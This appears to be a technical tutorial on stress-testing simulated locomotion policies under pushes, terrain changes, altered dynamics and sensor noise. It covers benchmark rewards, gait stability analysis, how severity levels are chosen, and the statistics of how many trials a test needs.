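# Robustness stress tests for simulated locomotion policies: pushes, terrain, changed dynamics and sensor noise

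## Simulated walking robots, benchmark scores and what a stress test changes

A locomotion policy is a learned controller that makes a simulated or real robot walk, run or hop. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning. The robot tries out movements in a physics simulation, a formula assigns a numerical reward to each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward in later attempts. An episode lasts until the robot falls or reaches a time limit, and the sum of its rewards is called the return. Papers usually report the average return over multiple episodes, and readers use it to compare policies.

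A benchmark score nearly always comes from one simulated world, the nominal environment, with one set of body masses, one friction coefficient, flat ground, exact sensors and no pushes. In a stress test, the tester freezes the trained policy so that it stops learning, then runs it with some of these conditions changed. The tester chooses what to change and by how much (the severity, in newtons, kilograms, degrees or milliseconds where possible) and records how often and how badly the policy fails.

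### The control loop

Hopper, for example, is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. At each control step, the simulation produces an observation, which is a list of 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. The policy, usually a neural network, maps that list to an action of three numbers, one per joint. The action drives the motors, the physics engine advances the simulation by a few milliseconds, and the simulation returns a new observation and a reward.

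On the standard benchmarks the action is a torque command, which a gear setting in the robot's model file can scale before it reaches the joint. Many other controllers, especially for real four-legged robots, output a target angle $q^*$ for each joint instead. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then computes the torque from the joint's present angle $q$ and speed $\dot q$:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

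The first term acts like a spring pulling the joint to its target, and the second acts like a damper. With $k_p = 20$ N·m per radian, $k_d = 0.5$, an error of 0.3 radians and a joint speed of 2 radians per second, the torque is 6 − 1 = 5 N·m. The difference matters for testing because a PD joint pushed out of place resists before the policy reacts.

MuJoCo, the physics engine these benchmarks use, covers both direct torque and PD control with one formula. The *Computation* chapter of its manual gives the force of an ordinary actuator as $a u + b_0 + b_1 l + b_2 \dot l$, where $u$ is the command and $l$ is the actuator's length, which for a simple hinge is the joint angle. Setting the three $b$ terms to zero leaves a direct torque. Setting $a = k_p$, $b_0 = 0$, $b_1 = -k_p$ and $b_2 = -k_d$ gives the PD law.

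The engine then solves the equation of motion

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + f$$

for the acceleration $\dot v$. Here $M$ holds the masses and inertias, $c$ gravity and the forces that come from the body's own rotation, $\tau$ the motor, damping and outside forces, and $f$ the forces from contact with the ground and from joint limits. On Hopper the engine integrates over 0.002 seconds and repeats this four times with the same action, so the policy acts every 0.008 seconds, or 125 times a second.

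MuJoCo simulations are deterministic apart from optional sensor noise, as MuJoCo's *Simulation* explains. If the policy does not sample its actions at random, the same start state and software version reproduce the same episode, so a tester can rerun it with a push added and attribute any difference to the push.

### The benchmark bodies and their rewards

Most published scores come from a handful of simulated bodies in Gymnasium, a software library maintained by the Farama Foundation. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library as providing a common interface between environments and training algorithms, along with a set of ready-made environments. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the models of these bodies to about 2012 and calls them "not realistic relative to actual robot systems", while noting that hundreds if not thousands of papers use them.

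The defaults of version 5, below, come from the manual entries Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

| Body | Motors | Control step | Survival bonus per step | Control-cost weight | Start noise | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg, planar) | 3 | 0.008 s | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | torso below 0.7 m, or tilt beyond 0.2 rad (11°) |
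| Walker2d (two legs, planar) | 6 | 0.008 s | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 rad (57°) |
| HalfCheetah (front and back leg, planar) | 6 | 0.05 s | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | nothing |
| Ant (four legs, 3D) | 8 | 0.05 s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid (two legs and arms, 3D) | 17 | 0.015 s | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

Every episode stops after 1,000 control steps at the latest. The reward at each step has the form

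$$r_t = \text{survival bonus} + w_f\,\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - w_c\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

so it pays for staying up, for forward speed, and charges for large motor commands. The speed weight $w_f$ is 1, except on Humanoid, where it is 1.25. Ant and Humanoid also lose a little for hard contacts.

Gymnasium lists 3,800 as Hopper's reward threshold. A full episode contributes 1,000 in survival bonus, and the control cost subtracts at most 3. The remaining 2,800 comes from moving forward at about 2.8 metres per second for eight seconds, or some 22 metres. Ant's threshold in Farama Foundation's *Ant* is 6,000, which takes at least 5 metres per second. A Hopper that stood still without falling would score about 1,000, and a motionless Humanoid would score close to 5,000. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and no rule that ends the episode after a fall, so one that flips onto its back and keeps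 sliding forward goes on collecting reward, and its return does not show that it fell.

The start noise is the random jitter on the initial positions and velocities. Hopper starts upright, with each position coordinate within 5 millimetres or 0.3 degrees of the same pose. According to *MuJoCo*, the Farama Foundation's overview of the environments, all their randomness comes from this initial state. A Hopper score averaged over 100 episodes therefore measures performance precisely, but only from nearly identical starts.

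Two returns are comparable only if they also share the same environment version and the same method of choosing actions. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9; version 5 sets both to 1.9. Humanoid's contact cost was always zero in version 4 because of a bug. A score without a version number is therefore ambiguous. During training, a policy usually samples each action around a mean in order to explore. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) report one return for the sampled actions and another for the mean action. Testers should use either sampled or mean actions throughout a stress test and state which they used.

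### The score as a function of the environment

Researchers usually describe such a task formally as a Markov decision process. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) write it as a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, p, r, \gamma, \rho_0, T)$, where $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal A$ are the sets of possible states and actions, $p$ is the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $r$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of start states, and $T$ is the time limit.

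For stress testing it is convenient to make the dependence on the physical set-up explicit. Let $\xi$ be a vector of everything the tester may change, so that the transition probabilities become $p_\xi$. In Packer and colleagues' version of Hopper, $\xi$ has three entries (a factor that multiplies the motor forces, the density of the torso, and friction), with the nominal value $\xi_0 = (0.75,\ 1000,\ 0.8)$. In a broader test it also holds the size of a push, the slope of the ground or the delay of a sensor. The score of policy $\pi$ is then

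$$J(\pi, \xi) = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over start states, the policy's own sampling and any noise that $\xi$ switches on. Training algorithms generally multiply each reward by $\gamma^t$; the formula here leaves the discount out, to match the total reward per episode that benchmarks use.

A benchmark score is $J(\pi, \xi_0)$, the value of this function at one point. A stress test keeps $\pi$ fixed and estimates $J(\pi, \xi)$ for every $\xi$ in some set $\Xi$. The policy normally does not receive $\xi$ as an input. If the torso becomes heavier, for example, the policy gets no direct measurement of the change, although a policy with memory can infer something about it from how the body responds.

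The tester can also replace the return with a success rate, the share of episodes that meet a criterion fixed in advance. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, Packer and colleagues use walking 20 metres as the criterion. They chose it because a heavier torso changes the energy the robot spends, and therefore the reward in their version of the task, but doesn't change the distance required for success.

### Summarising a set of scores

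Suppose a tester runs one Hopper policy in five conditions and gets these mean returns (the numbers are invented): 3,600 in the nominal environment, 3,500 with a heavier torso, 3,400 on slippery ground, 1,200 with weakened motors, and 300 with a push to the torso.

The average weights each condition by a distribution $q$, which the tester chooses:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\xi\sim q}\,[J(\pi,\xi)]$$

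With equal weights, the average is 12,000 / 5 = 2,400. A policy that scored a mediocre 2,400 in all five conditions would have the same average but behave very differently.

The worst case is the lowest score over the stated set:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi)$$

which here is 300. It is only the worst of what the tester tried. Adding a condition can lower it and can never raise it.

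CVaR, the conditional value at risk, sits between them. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of conditions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\xi\sim q}\,[\,J(\pi,\xi)\mid J(\pi,\xi)\le y_\alpha\,],\quad P_{\xi\sim q}(J(\pi,\xi)\le y_\alpha)=\alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is the average of the worst two of the five conditions, (300 + 1,200) / 2 = 750. It equals the worst case at $\alpha = 0.2$ and the average of all five at $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ does not cover a whole number of conditions, the last one included gets partial weight. For $\alpha = 0.3$, CVaR is (0.2 × 300 + 0.1 × 1,200) / 0.3 = 600.

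The choice of test conditions can change these figures as much as the policy does. Adding five mild conditions in which the policy scores 3,500 each raises the average to 2,950 and the 40% CVaR from 750 to 2,100, but the worst case stays at 300 and the robot is no sturdier. A summary score therefore means little without the list of conditions used to calculate it.

The individual entries are also easy to misread. At 3.6 reward per step, a return of 300 means the Hopper fell after about 83 steps, or two thirds of a second. If the same push had come later and the Hopper had fallen at step 900, the return would have been about 3,240, and the score would look good. A mean of 1,200 could come from a robot that always falls a third of the way through, or from one that finishes a third of its episodes and falls immediately in the rest.

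### Where a test can intervene

Every change in a stress test enters the control loop at one of a few places.

- Forces on the body. MuJoCo has one input for forces and torques on any body part and another for torques at the joints, both separate from the motor commands. The engine does not clear them after a step, so a script that sets a push and forgets to reset it has created a permanent wind. A push of 0.2 seconds lasts 25 control steps on Hopper and four on Ant. Size is relative as well: Ant stands 75 centimetres tall but weighs only 0.91 kilograms, so a 10-newton push exceeds its whole weight.

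- Dynamics parameters. Masses, damping, friction and motor strength are constants in the model file, and changing them alters the terms of the equation of motion. Gymnasium accepts a modified file in place of the default one.

- The ground. Slopes, steps and rough surfaces act through the contact forces. The fall rules in the table need attention here, because they use the torso's absolute height. A Hopper going steadily downhill will eventually drop below 0.7 metres and end its episode without having fallen.

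- Observations. The tester can add noise or a constant offset, or blank out some entries, between the simulation and the policy. The Gymnasium bodies take joint positions and velocities straight from the simulator's state, so MuJoCo's sensor-noise option does not touch those numbers, and the tester has to corrupt the observation itself.

- Actions. Noise, scaling or a dead motor can come between the policy and the joint. With direct torque control, halving the action is the same as halving the motor's strength. With a PD controller it halves the target angle, which asks for a different posture.

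- Timing. Observations can arrive late, commands can take effect late, and motors can respond sluggishly. MuJoCo can model a slow motor as a filter whose output $w$ follows the command $u$ according to $\dot w = (u - w)/t_c$; after one time constant $t_c$ the output has covered about 63% of a sudden change. The tester can also make the policy act less often by raising the number of physics steps per action. Doubling that number on Hopper stretches a 1,000-step episode from 8 to 16 seconds, so the robot must then stay up twice as long for the same return.

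A tester may pick the changes by hand, draw them at random, or leave the choice to an adversary, a second learned policy rewarded for making the first one fail.

### Nominal, interpolation and extrapolation

How much a result says about a policy depends on what the policy met in training. The nominal condition is $\xi_0$. Interpolation means testing inside the range of conditions that training covered, and extrapolation means testing outside it. Packer and colleagues' ranges for Hopper are a usable example:

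| Parameter | Nominal | Inner range | Outer ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power factor | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 and 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 and 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 and 1.1–1.4 |

If a policy was trained with domain randomization, drawing new values from the inner range in every episode, testing it at a torso density of 1,200 is interpolation and testing it at 1,400 is extrapolation. If it was trained only at the nominal values, testing it at 1,200 is already extrapolation. Anyone comparing two policies on the same test therefore has to know how each was trained.

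Packer and colleagues' extreme environments draw all three parameters from the outer ranges at once, so they lie in the eight corners of the parameter space. A Hopper with density 1,400 and ordinary friction and power is in neither the inner box nor the corners, and the same is true of about three quarters of the combinations in the table, by volume. A tester who moves one parameter past its training range and leaves the others at their nominal values tests only combinations outside both regions.

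## How a policy can score well and still fall after a small push

A robot that walks steadily repeats nearly the same motion with every stride, so its joint angles and velocities trace a closed loop. Engineers call this loop a stable limit cycle if the robot returns to it after a small disturbance. The effect of a push depends on how far from the loop the robot can recover and how quickly it returns. A policy that recovers slowly, and only from small deviations, can still earn a high return because the benchmark rarely takes the robot off the loop.

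### Errors from one step to the next

Engineers usually study a gait by looking at it once per step, for instance at the instant a foot lands. These snapshots make up a Poincaré section. The function that turns one snapshot into the next is the return map, which has nothing to do with the return that sums up rewards. If $s_k$ is the robot's state at landing number $k$, then

$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k)$$

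and a steady gait is a fixed point, a state $s^*$ with $F(s^*) = s^*$. Write $x_k = s_k - s^*$ for the error at landing $k$. As long as the error is small, each step multiplies it by roughly the same factor:

$$x_{k+1} = \lambda x_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_k = \lambda^k x_0$$

Suppose a push makes the foot land 8 cm from its usual place. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the error is 4 cm after one step, 2 cm after two and 1 cm after three. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it is still about 7 cm after three steps, and the robot needs 41 steps to bring it down to 1 cm. If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, errors grow and the gait can't last. If $\lambda$ is negative, the robot overshoots. With $\lambda = -0.5$, for example, the foot lands 4 cm off on the other side, then 2 cm off on the original side.

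A correction that is too strong can cause overshooting. *Swing-Leg Retraction for Limit Cycle Walkers Improves Disturbance Rejection* examines walkers that move the swinging leg backwards just before it lands. Mild retraction removed a disturbance in the fewest steps. Slower retraction gave a positive $\lambda$ and a sluggish recovery, while faster retraction made $\lambda$ negative, meaning the walker overshot.

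A real gait has more than one kind of error. Hopper's state at landing has ten independent numbers, not counting the distance travelled, so $\lambda$ becomes a ten-by-ten matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, called Floquet multipliers, replace the single $\lambda$, and after a few steps the one with the largest magnitude dominates. A tester can estimate the matrix in simulation by saving the state at a landing, shifting one number slightly, running to the next landing and recording how much the state there has changed. Repeating this for each of the ten numbers gives the matrix one column at a time.

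The benchmark score doesn't measure any of this. If two Hoppers start exactly on cycles with the same speed and motor effort, $x_0$ is zero, so the error stays zero whatever $\lambda$ is, and both collect the same return. Actual episodes begin from standing, so the policy also has to move from there into the gait, but it starts from almost the same pose every time and takes almost the same route.

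### How far off the cycle a robot can recover

The formula with $\lambda$ holds only near the cycle. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the robot returns to its gait, and it can be tiny even when $\lambda$ indicates a stable gait. In *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005) analysed one of the simplest possible walkers, two rigid legs joined at the hip that walk down a slope of 0.004 radians without a motor. Its gait is stable, since small errors die out. To find the basin, they divided the possible starting conditions into small cells, simulated one step from the centre of each, and followed the chain from cell to cell until it reached either the steady gait or a failure. The basin covered 0.3% of the area that the best possible control of the swinging leg could have made safe.

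They then added a spring and damper at the hip to swing the leg forward faster. Stiffer springs made the basin larger but left the fixed point in about the same place. Walkers with soft and stiff springs would therefore look nearly identical on an undisturbed slope, and someone would have to disturb them to tell them apart.

Basin size and $\lambda$ are separate properties, and both affect whether a robot survives repeated pushes. Suppose the two gaits with $\lambda$ of 0.5 and 0.95 each have a basin that reaches 20 cm from the cycle, and a push adds 8 cm of error in the same direction every three steps (all invented numbers). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the error never exceeds about 9 cm. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it reaches 8 cm, then 15, then 21, and the robot falls at the third push. With $\lambda = 0.5$ but a basin of only 5 cm, the robot would fall at the first push.

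*A Disturbance Rejection Measure for Limit Cycle Walkers* (Hobbelen and Wisse, 2007) proposes the gait sensitivity norm as an alternative to the basin of attraction, which takes a long time to compute, and Floquet multipliers, which correlate poorly with how well a walker actually copes with disturbances. The norm measures how strongly a quantity linked to falling, such as step time, reacts to a disturbance of a given size over the steps that follow. In a simple walking model with varied slope, foot radius and hip stiffness, it predicted actual disturbance rejection with an average correlation of 93%. It takes no longer to compute than the multipliers.

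Rough ground disturbs a walker at every step, so no gait repeats exactly, and under many kinds of random variation every walker falls sooner or later. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, therefore borrowed a term from physics for states that last long but not forever, and measured walkers by the average number of steps before a fall. Once a walker has settled into its gait and the influence of its start has faded, its chance $p$ of falling at the next step is roughly constant, and the expected number of steps is

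$$M \approx \frac{1}{p}$$

Two unpowered two-legged walkers that differ only in how their mass is distributed can both walk forever on a constant slope of 4 degrees, so a test on that slope would give both a perfect score. When the slope varied randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of half a degree, one walker took about 180,000 steps on average before falling and the other took about 20.

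A walker can also fall without wobbling first. Byl and Tedrake simulated a rimless, eight-spoked wheel rolling down uneven ground, and most of its failures came suddenly during ordinary rolling rather than after the wheel had already slowed. A video of a robot walking steadily is therefore weak evidence about its next step on rough ground.

### Learned gaits that never settle into a cycle

The idea of a single repeating loop comes from simple machines, and some learned policies do not fit it. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, to train several policies for a planar, 70-kilogram two-legged robot on flat ground without pushes. The policy with the highest reward did not fall when undisturbed, but its landings never settled into a repeating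 pattern over 250 gait cycles. They moved irregularly within a limited region, which mathematicians call chaotic motion.

The tests then added 1,000-newton pushes to the torso, each lasting 0.008 seconds. The impulse is only 8 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of a 70-kilogram body by 11 centimetres per second. With a 60% chance of a push in every gait cycle, the expected time to a fall was about 32 steps, and with a 20% chance about 117. The calculation advances one full left-right cycle at a time, so if "steps" means those cycles, the highest-scoring policy of the batch, which could walk indefinitely without pushes, would fall about once every 20 pushes in both cases.

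Such irregular motion seems to be common. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how quickly two runs of the same policy separate when they start almost identically. It tests policies trained with three widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. On several walking and running tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, runs that started 0.0001 units apart ended up on clearly different paths with all three algorithms.

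A chaotic gait has no fixed point, so $\lambda$ in the simple sense no longer applies, but there is still a set of states from which the robot can keep going. In a rerun with a push, the robot may never return to the path it would have taken, and that alone is not a failure. The tester should check whether it is still upright and moving forward.

### Start states and termination rules

Rajeswaran and colleagues made the best-known early case that benchmark training produces fragile gaits. In 2017 they were mainly asking whether locomotion needs neural networks at all. Their simplest policy was linear. It multiplies each observation by a weight, adds the results up for each motor and adds a constant, which for Hopper means 36 numbers in total. A slightly richer policy, which they called RBF after radial basis functions, first passes random mixtures of the observations through a sine function:

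$$y_i = \sin\left(\frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\,s_j}{\nu} + \phi_i\right)$$

The mixing weights $P_{ij}$ and phases $\phi_i$ are random and stay fixed, and $\nu$ sets the scale. Training adjusts only a linear layer on top of these features.

They trained the linear and RBF policies with a natural policy gradient, which limits how much each update changes the policy's behaviour. For neural networks, they used scores that other people had posted on the OpenAI Gym website instead of training their own. The returns below for the linear and RBF policies use the mean action.

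| Body | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

On Walker the three returns lie within about 12% of each other. These scores were no reason to prefer a neural network, and they did not show what would happen when the researchers disturbed the robots. The researchers wrote that a conventionally trained policy learned a limit cycle for walking but "cannot recover from any perturbations". The walker did well from an upright start near its usual gait, but it fell after small disturbances and could not get up. A simulated swimmer could not turn back once something changed its heading.

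Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the design of the tasks, in particular the narrow range of start states and the rules that end an episode early. A policy learns from the states it visits. If every episode starts from nearly the same pose and stops as soon as the torso leans or sinks too far, those states all lie close to the policy's normal motion. The current Hopper, for example, has an 11-degree tilt limit, so training never corrects the policy's commands at larger angles, and the policy cannot learn a recovery that briefly needs 15 degrees of tilt.

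Their remedy was to widen the training. In the modified Walker task some episodes began with the robot lying on the ground, so it had to learn to get up as well as to walk. They removed the termination rules and changed the reward to charge for the torso being at the wrong height. They also altered some of the physics by adding mass or weakening the joints. To test the effect on Hopper and Walker, they compared three training configurations:

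- with termination rules;
- without termination rules, but still with narrow start states;
- with diverse start states.

In the test, the researchers started every robot from the same position and velocity, applied a force along its direction of travel for half a second, and recorded how far it got. For the swimmer, which has no termination rule, they changed the heading by up to 90 degrees either way and compared only two conditions, narrow and diverse start states.

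The policies were not pushed during training, so any resistance to pushes had to come from the states they had visited. Training from diverse start states gave the best results, and RBF policies were more robust than linear ones. Linear policies could still learn to get up and move forward in the modified Walker task, but with a less efficient gait.

The result supports the explanation, with some limits. The new tasks changed start states, rewards and physics together, so comparing an original benchmark policy with one from a modified task can't isolate a single cause. Comparing the three configurations comes closer. Distance also doesn't distinguish staying upright from recovering after a fall, because a robot that has practised getting up may cover the same ground as one that never falls. The paper reports its robustness results only as plots, so there are no exact figures to compare with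 later work, and each learning curve uses three training runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not regard their interactive pushes as the ultimate test of robustness.

### How general the fragility is

Some learned policies do recover from pushes, so "cannot recover from any perturbations" is too strong as a general claim. DeepMimic, a 2018 system that taught simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, withstood large pushes that were not part of its training. More recent tests of widely used algorithms on the benchmark bodies show that some policies recover and others do not.

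*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for controllers that AI coding agents write as ordinary programs. For comparison, it includes policies trained by reinforcement learning in the unmodified simulation. The TD3 policy for Hopper has a return of 3,532, but when the simulation was changed in four different ways, it stayed up in every episode under one change, in 62% of episodes under another and in none under the other two. The TD3 policy for Walker2d has a return of 4,701, but it fell when the motors were 20% weaker.

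Humanoid held up better. Wei and colleagues trained its policy with SAC to a return of 5,579, and it resisted pushes to some extent even though its training included none. They then assembled a suite of changed conditions, including a 75-newton push, that the policy still passed in at least 90% of episodes. In separate tests, it succeeded in 60% of episodes with 100-newton pushes, about 62% with motors 20% weaker, and only 5% with sensor noise and delay. Each of these policies came from a single training run, and another run of the same algorithm might have produced a sturdier or weaker one.

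The same benchmark includes a recent linear policy that is fragile like those of 2017. A coding agent searched for the weights of a linear controller for Walker2d and found one that reached a return of 5,265, well above the TD3 policy's, but survived none of the four changes. A controller built on SIMBICON, a classic hand-designed method for keeping a two-legged figure balanced, reached only 69% of the TD3 policy's return but survived all four.

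Two other tests use some of the same bodies but are harder to interpret. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) reports that SAC performed worse on HalfCheetah under disturbances, but a lower return on that body could mean either a slower run or a fall. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies horizontal and vertical wind to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Its charts mark a range of wind strengths as within the training distribution, so the policies were apparently trained with wind, and their results can't show how a policy trained without it would do.

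The Humanoid policy coped with a 75-newton push, while the policies of 2017 failed after small ones. Termination rules may be part of the reason. Humanoid's standard rule, unlike Hopper's, sets no limit on tilt, so the robot can lean a long way and still gather experience. Exploration may also matter, because SAC rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and this randomness acts like small, constant disturbances throughout training. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 policies also trained with random variation in their actions. The two cases also differ in bodies, forces and algorithms. To separate these causes, researchers could train the same algorithm on the same body with several noise levels and termination rules, then push every resulting policy equally hard.

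## Deciding in advance what counts as failure, how severe to go and how many trials to run

Wei and colleagues' Humanoid policy coped far better with 75-newton pushes than with 100-newton ones. Anyone who chose the force after seeing those results could make the policy look robust or fragile. Choosing the definition of a fall or the number of episodes afterward could have the same effect, so testers should write down the failure criterion, the severities and the number of trials before the first test episode.

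### Return or success rate

A Walker2d policy with a return of 4,700 earns about 1,000 for staying up and 3,700 for moving forward. If its average return drops by 15% when the torso gets heavier, the robot may be walking a fifth slower without ever falling, or it may be walking as fast as before but falling at the very start of 15% of its episodes. The average return is the same in both cases, but the robot has become less stable only in the second.

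A success rate distinguishes a policy that walks slowly from one that sometimes falls, because it stays at 100% for the first and drops to 85% for the second. Packer and colleagues' 20-metre criterion also stays the same when the robot gets heavier. They add that two implementations of the same body can have different reward functions in their code, which makes their returns incomparable, but a tester can apply the 20-metre criterion to both.

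Scoring each trial only as a success or a failure loses detail. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Similarly, a robot that staggers over the finishing line counts the same as one that walks over it comfortably.

In *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross difficult terrain with a depth camera. In their simulated test, the robot succeeds if its base moves more than 5 metres forward within 30 seconds without a reset. They command speeds between 0.4 and 1.0 metres per second. Even at the slowest commanded speed, 5 metres takes only 12.5 seconds, so a robot moving at less than half the commanded speed could still succeed. A success rate also can't distinguish between robots that all finish, but they separately measured how badly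 the feet stumbled against the terrain. On simulated stairs with 35-centimetre treads, two older methods of reconstructing the terrain from camera images had stumble penalties 7 to 11 times as large as the new method's.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend using several measures alongside the success rate and describing how the policy fails. For a walking robot, it is sensible to make success the main result and also record speed, motor effort and the cause of each failure.

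### Gaits that escape the fall detector

A program decides whether the robot has fallen, and a policy can pass this check with a gait that no observer would call good walking. Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, probably encountered this problem when comparing four kinds of policy commands: joint torques, target angles for PD controllers, target joint speeds, and activations of simulated muscles. They trained a two-dimensional biped, dog and raptor to imitate reference motions. An episode ended if any part of the trunk touched the ground for an extended period, and the policy received no reward for the remaining steps.

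On flat ground, the dog's torque policy was the worst of the four at bounding. It scored 0.80 on a scale from the lowest possible reward to the highest, against 0.98 for the target-angle policy. But on bumpy ground, the torque and target-angle policies both did much better than the other two. The torque policy moved with an unnatural jitter. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept the trunk from resting on the ground long enough to trigger the fall detector, so the episode continued and the dog kept collecting reward.

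They did not test this explanation. A tester could do so by logging every trunk contact, however brief, and scoring the same episodes again under a stricter rule. If the torque policy then dropped to last place, its apparent robustness would have come from the detector. The strictest rule isn't always the best, though, because a dog that brushes a bump and runs on has not fallen. Where the right threshold is unclear, the tester can report results for both a lenient one and a strict one. It also helps to watch a random sample of the successful episodes, because people tend to replay only the failures and would miss falls that were scored as successes.

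### Choosing the severity

For a real robot, the tester can set the test range by weighing the payload the robot will carry, measuring the slopes on its route, timing the delay between sensor and motor, or using measured estimation errors. A result then has a clear meaning, such as "walks with the 4-kilogram battery". The Gymnasium bodies do not correspond to any real machine, so the tester has no such measurements to set the range.

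The training range can also guide the choice of severity. Testing at its edge, then at 1.5 and 2 times its width, shows how quickly performance drops outside it.

The tester can also raise the severity until a reference policy fails, which is roughly how Packer and colleagues set their ranges by hand. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, show why this is sometimes necessary. They trained policies to use as little information from their observations as possible, and tested them on Ant by multiplying the mass of every body part or reducing the friction. They otherwise followed the 2019 set-up of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, but made much larger changes because standard reinforcement learning already survived the smaller ones, which would have left little room for improvement. With the larger changes, the new policies held up better than an ordinary one.

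The method has two weaknesses. A change large enough to separate two policies may be larger than anything a robot will meet. And a researcher who keeps raising the severity until the new policy wins will often find a level where it does. A fairer procedure is to set the severity levels using a reference policy that isn't in the comparison, and then keep them fixed.

A test is uninformative when every policy passes it (a ceiling effect) or every policy fails it (a floor effect). Snyder and colleagues found a ceiling effect on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task. Policies trained with SAC and TD3 both earned the maximum reward in every episode, so even 1,000 episodes each could not separate them. Sun and colleagues' method succeeded in 96 of 100 runs on their hardest simulated stepping stones, while the two older methods succeeded in 3 and 0. The test easily separates the new method from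 the older ones, but the floor effect leaves almost no evidence about which of the older ones is better.

Testing policies at a range of severities avoids both problems, and it can also reveal that their ranking changes as severity increases. The success rates below are invented.

| Push (newton-seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 100% | 97% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
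| Policy B | 100% | 92% | 85% | 76% | 45% | 2% |

A tester who tried only 20 newton-seconds would prefer policy A, and one who tried only 30 would prefer B. If we draw straight lines between the points, A keeps a success rate of 90% up to about 22 newton-seconds and B only up to 13. The success rate drops to 50% at about 32 for A and 38 for B. A is the better choice if the robot will mostly meet small pushes. Five to seven levels are usually enough, as long as the lowest is zero and the highest makes nearly every policy fail.

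### How many trials

If a policy falls in 5 of 100 trials, its true failure rate could easily be 3% or 8%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For $k$ events in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

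Five falls in 100 trials give an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. Fifty falls in 1,000 give 3.8% to 6.5%, so ten times as many trials make the interval about a third as wide.

A policy's failure rate can be above zero even if it never falls in a test. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no falls in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives roughly $p = 3/n$, so 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound is weak with few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates a lower bound of only 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, using a slightly stricter two-sided convention.

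These bounds apply only to disturbances drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a bound from pushes of up to 30 newton-seconds does not cover pushes of 40. Even within the tested range, if one combination of push, direction and timing in 10,000 makes the robot fall, 1,000 random trials will miss it about nine times out of ten.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%, each policy needs about

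$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 50% against 70% this is about 90. For 60% against 70% it is about 353, and *Physical AI* gives 356 from a slightly fuller calculation. Telling 90% from 95% takes about 430.

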